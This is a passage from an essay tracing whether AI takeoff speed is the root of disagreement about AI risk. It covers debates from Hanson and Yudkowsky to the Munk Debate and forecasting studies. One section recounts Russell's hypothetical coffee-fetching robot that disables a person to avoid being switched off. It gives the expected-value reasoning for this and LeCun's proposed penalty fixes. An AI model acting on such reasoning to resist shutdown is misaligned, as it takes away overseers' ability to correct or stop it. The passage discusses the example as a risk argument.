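Christiano presented the question as a long-running debate, opening with "Futurists have argued for years". He described a choice between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm, which is close to what Hanson and Yudkowsky had called local and global takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that his definition of slow takeoff by economic growth also resembles Hanson's approach.

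Yudkowsky joined the next round even less spontaneously, since he was responding to a request from Ngo. He placed Christiano in the older debate and thought the essay shared the outlook of Hanson's side. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange, he answered Christiano's treatment of chimpanzees by repeatedly appealing to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 sequel to the debate with Hanson. He complained that Christiano's argument returned to an intuition that progress is smooth, whereas he had tried in that report to work out the returns on investment in known cases.

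Ngo had his own reasons for asking about takeoff speed, since he and Yudkowsky reached the topic through their disagreement about alignment. But Ngo had titled his 2020 essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, so he knew the older debate well and could draw on Christiano's essay when speed came up. Someone who had never heard of that debate might have described the same disagreement as one about the order in which AI acquires its abilities.

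Readers also passed the question on. Scott Alexander followed the 2008 debate as it happened, soon after discovering the community around it. In Astral Codex Ten, he compared its iconic status among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates and wrote that the "gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Christiano. He also mentioned that Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversations, was married to Christiano. None of this weakens Cotra's reasons for calling takeoff speed central, but it means her view isn't independent evidence that it is.

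None of the main debates after Hanson and Yudkowsky's arrived at the question independently. Even those two were arguing about something that Vinge and Good had already raised.

### A shared question and separate answers

People who get a question from someone else can still reach their own answer. Hanson took up Vinge's claim to dispute it, using economic evidence that Vinge had not relied on. Christiano agreed with Hanson that progress would probably be gradual, but relied mainly on his own argument that a slightly worse AI would come first.

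Hanson and Christiano came to agree that progress will be gradual partly independently, since Christiano's argument about precursors doesn't depend on Hanson's figures for the growth of farming societies. But that both argued about speed is only weak evidence that speed divides optimists from pessimists, because their community was already debating it.

People who inherit a question can also inherit its wording. Vinge's two terms contrast short with long, but his own favourite scenario was fast and spread across many systems. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about whether a single project would get far ahead. Christiano's first sentence describes that dispute, but his definition concerns economic growth. Each could think he was continuing the same debate, which helps explain why people so often had to ask what "fast" meant. Their use of the same words for different things suggests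 an inherited vocabulary, since people who found the question separately would probably have used different words for the same thing.

But good questions also last. Biologists have asked how species arise for well over a century, and hardly any of them came up with the question themselves. They keep asking because the answer affects so much else. Vinge's reason for caring about speed, that people need time to respond, is a good one whether or not Yudkowsky first read it in Vinge. A better way to test whether speed is fundamental is to look at people outside this tradition who argue about AI risk.

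### LeCun, Russell and Bengio, 2019

In September 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that AI would have no urge to dominate, because the urge evolved in humans and nobody needs to build it into a machine. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagreed with him. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, asked LeCun to answer Russell's point.

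Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Somebody might switch it off before it finishes, and it can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the person. If delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance of being switched off, leaving the button alone is worth 0.99 on average and pressing it is worth 1. The best policy is therefore to press it, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

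LeCun accepted the logic of the example but denied that it was a realistic danger. He said designers would have to be very foolish to leave safeguards out of the robot's objective. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button would reduce the value of pressing it to 0.95, and the robot would leave the person alone. If the robot misbehaved in an unforeseen way, people could add another term. He also thought a second machine built only to stop a dangerous one would beat it, given similar computing power. He expected mistakes, as with early cars and jet airliners, but thought anything able to threaten humanity's existence would have to be designed for that purpose.

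None of these arguments includes a claim about how quickly AI would improve. Russell's is about what an AI with a simple goal would do, and LeCun's are about how competent its designers would be. People can assess both without forecasting the speed of improvement.

Still, LeCun's optimism depends on an assumption about speed. Engineers made airliners safer by investigating crashes, which they could do because each crash left most people alive to build the next aeroplane. His proposal to add a new term after bad behaviour works in the same way. It fails if the first serious misbehaviour leaves nobody able to correct the machine, which is more likely if abilities jump. Somebody trained in the older debate would have pointed this out and asked LeCun for his view of takeoff. Russell could make his case without discussing takeoff, because an AI that resists correction is a problem even if it improves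 slowly.

Russell's argument is an instance of Bostrom's instrumental convergence, an idea that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had set out in 2008. So the 2019 exchange wasn't wholly separate from the earlier literature. Its participants had taken up one question from that literature and left takeoff speed aside.

### The Munk Debate, 2023

LeCun and Bengio met again in Toronto in June 2023, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio, who had grown much more worried since 2019, argued for it alongside Max Tegmark, a physicist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce such risks. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

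Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI could surpass human abilities sooner than most people had expected, and that malicious people might misuse it or humanity might lose control of it. LeCun replied that existing systems lacked many abilities that even animals have, and that engineers would make later systems safe, as they had done with aircraft. Mitchell thought the catastrophic scenarios were speculative and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. She also questioned whether a machine could be clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions.

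The two sides disagreed about time, but mainly about when AI would reach human ability, or whether it would do so in any way worth fearing now. How long it would then take to reach superintelligence was a side issue. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and the sceptics gained only a few points by the end.

At least one participant, Tegmark, knew the older debate well; his 2017 book *Life 3.0* discusses fast and slow takeoffs at length. He chose to base his case on other arguments, but a public debate leaves little time for technical distinctions, and he had to persuade people who had never heard of takeoff.

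We can weigh these two cases against the older ones using invented numbers. Suppose an outside debate has a 70% chance of centring on speed if speed is the root of the disagreement, and a 20% chance if people merely inherited the question. Neither outside debate centred on speed, which has a probability of 0.3² = 0.09 on the first hypothesis and 0.8² = 0.64 on the second, so the result favours inheritance by about seven to one. Now suppose a debate between people who know the earlier ones has a 90% chance of centring on speed if speed is the root and an 80% chance if it isn't. Five such debates that all centred on speed favour the root hypothesis by only (0.9/0.8)⁵, or about 1.8 to one.

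Seven to one is probably too strong. People don't always name the belief their argument depends on, and LeCun's comparison with aircraft depends on gradual progress even if he doesn't say so. He has been explicit elsewhere, for example in saying that AI will reach the level of a cat before that of a human. If all four speakers in Toronto had been asked to estimate the risk after a sudden jump, their answers might have shown that speed mattered to them. The two debates are better evidence that people don't raise the question of speed unprompted than that the question is unimportant.

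### Two attempts to locate the disagreement

In 2025 two groups with sharply different forecasts published a joint article in *Asterisk* on what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be one. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and governments should look out for one. So if Kapoor and Narayanan came to expect strong AGI within a few years, they would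 apparently accept much of the other side's alarm. This favours the view that speed and timing are the root of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that Kapoor and Narayanan found the question independently, because although they drew on the economics of earlier technologies, much as Hanson did, their essay was partly a response to people who expected superintelligence soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, had taken a more systematic approach in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential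 catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The two groups discussed their reasons for weeks and looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

This result is discouraging for anybody who hopes that one near-term event will settle the argument. It doesn't directly test takeoff speed, because the questions had to resolve by 2030 and a takeoff might begin later. The participants also forecast the probability, over the next thousand years, of a broader set of harms that included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

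Some of the convergence must come from the broader definition, since a person can expect great harm from AI without expecting extinction. But the longer period probably matters too, which would mean that many sceptics doubted that disaster would come this century more than they doubted that AI could cause one. This gives the root hypothesis some support from people who mostly had not built careers around the older debates. Yet two sceptics who both expect trouble in the year 2500 could give the same two forecasts for different reasons. One may think that AGI is centuries away and that takeoff will then last a week, while the other may expect AGI by 2040 and a takeoff of several centuries. Only the second would disagree with the concerned group about takeoff speed.
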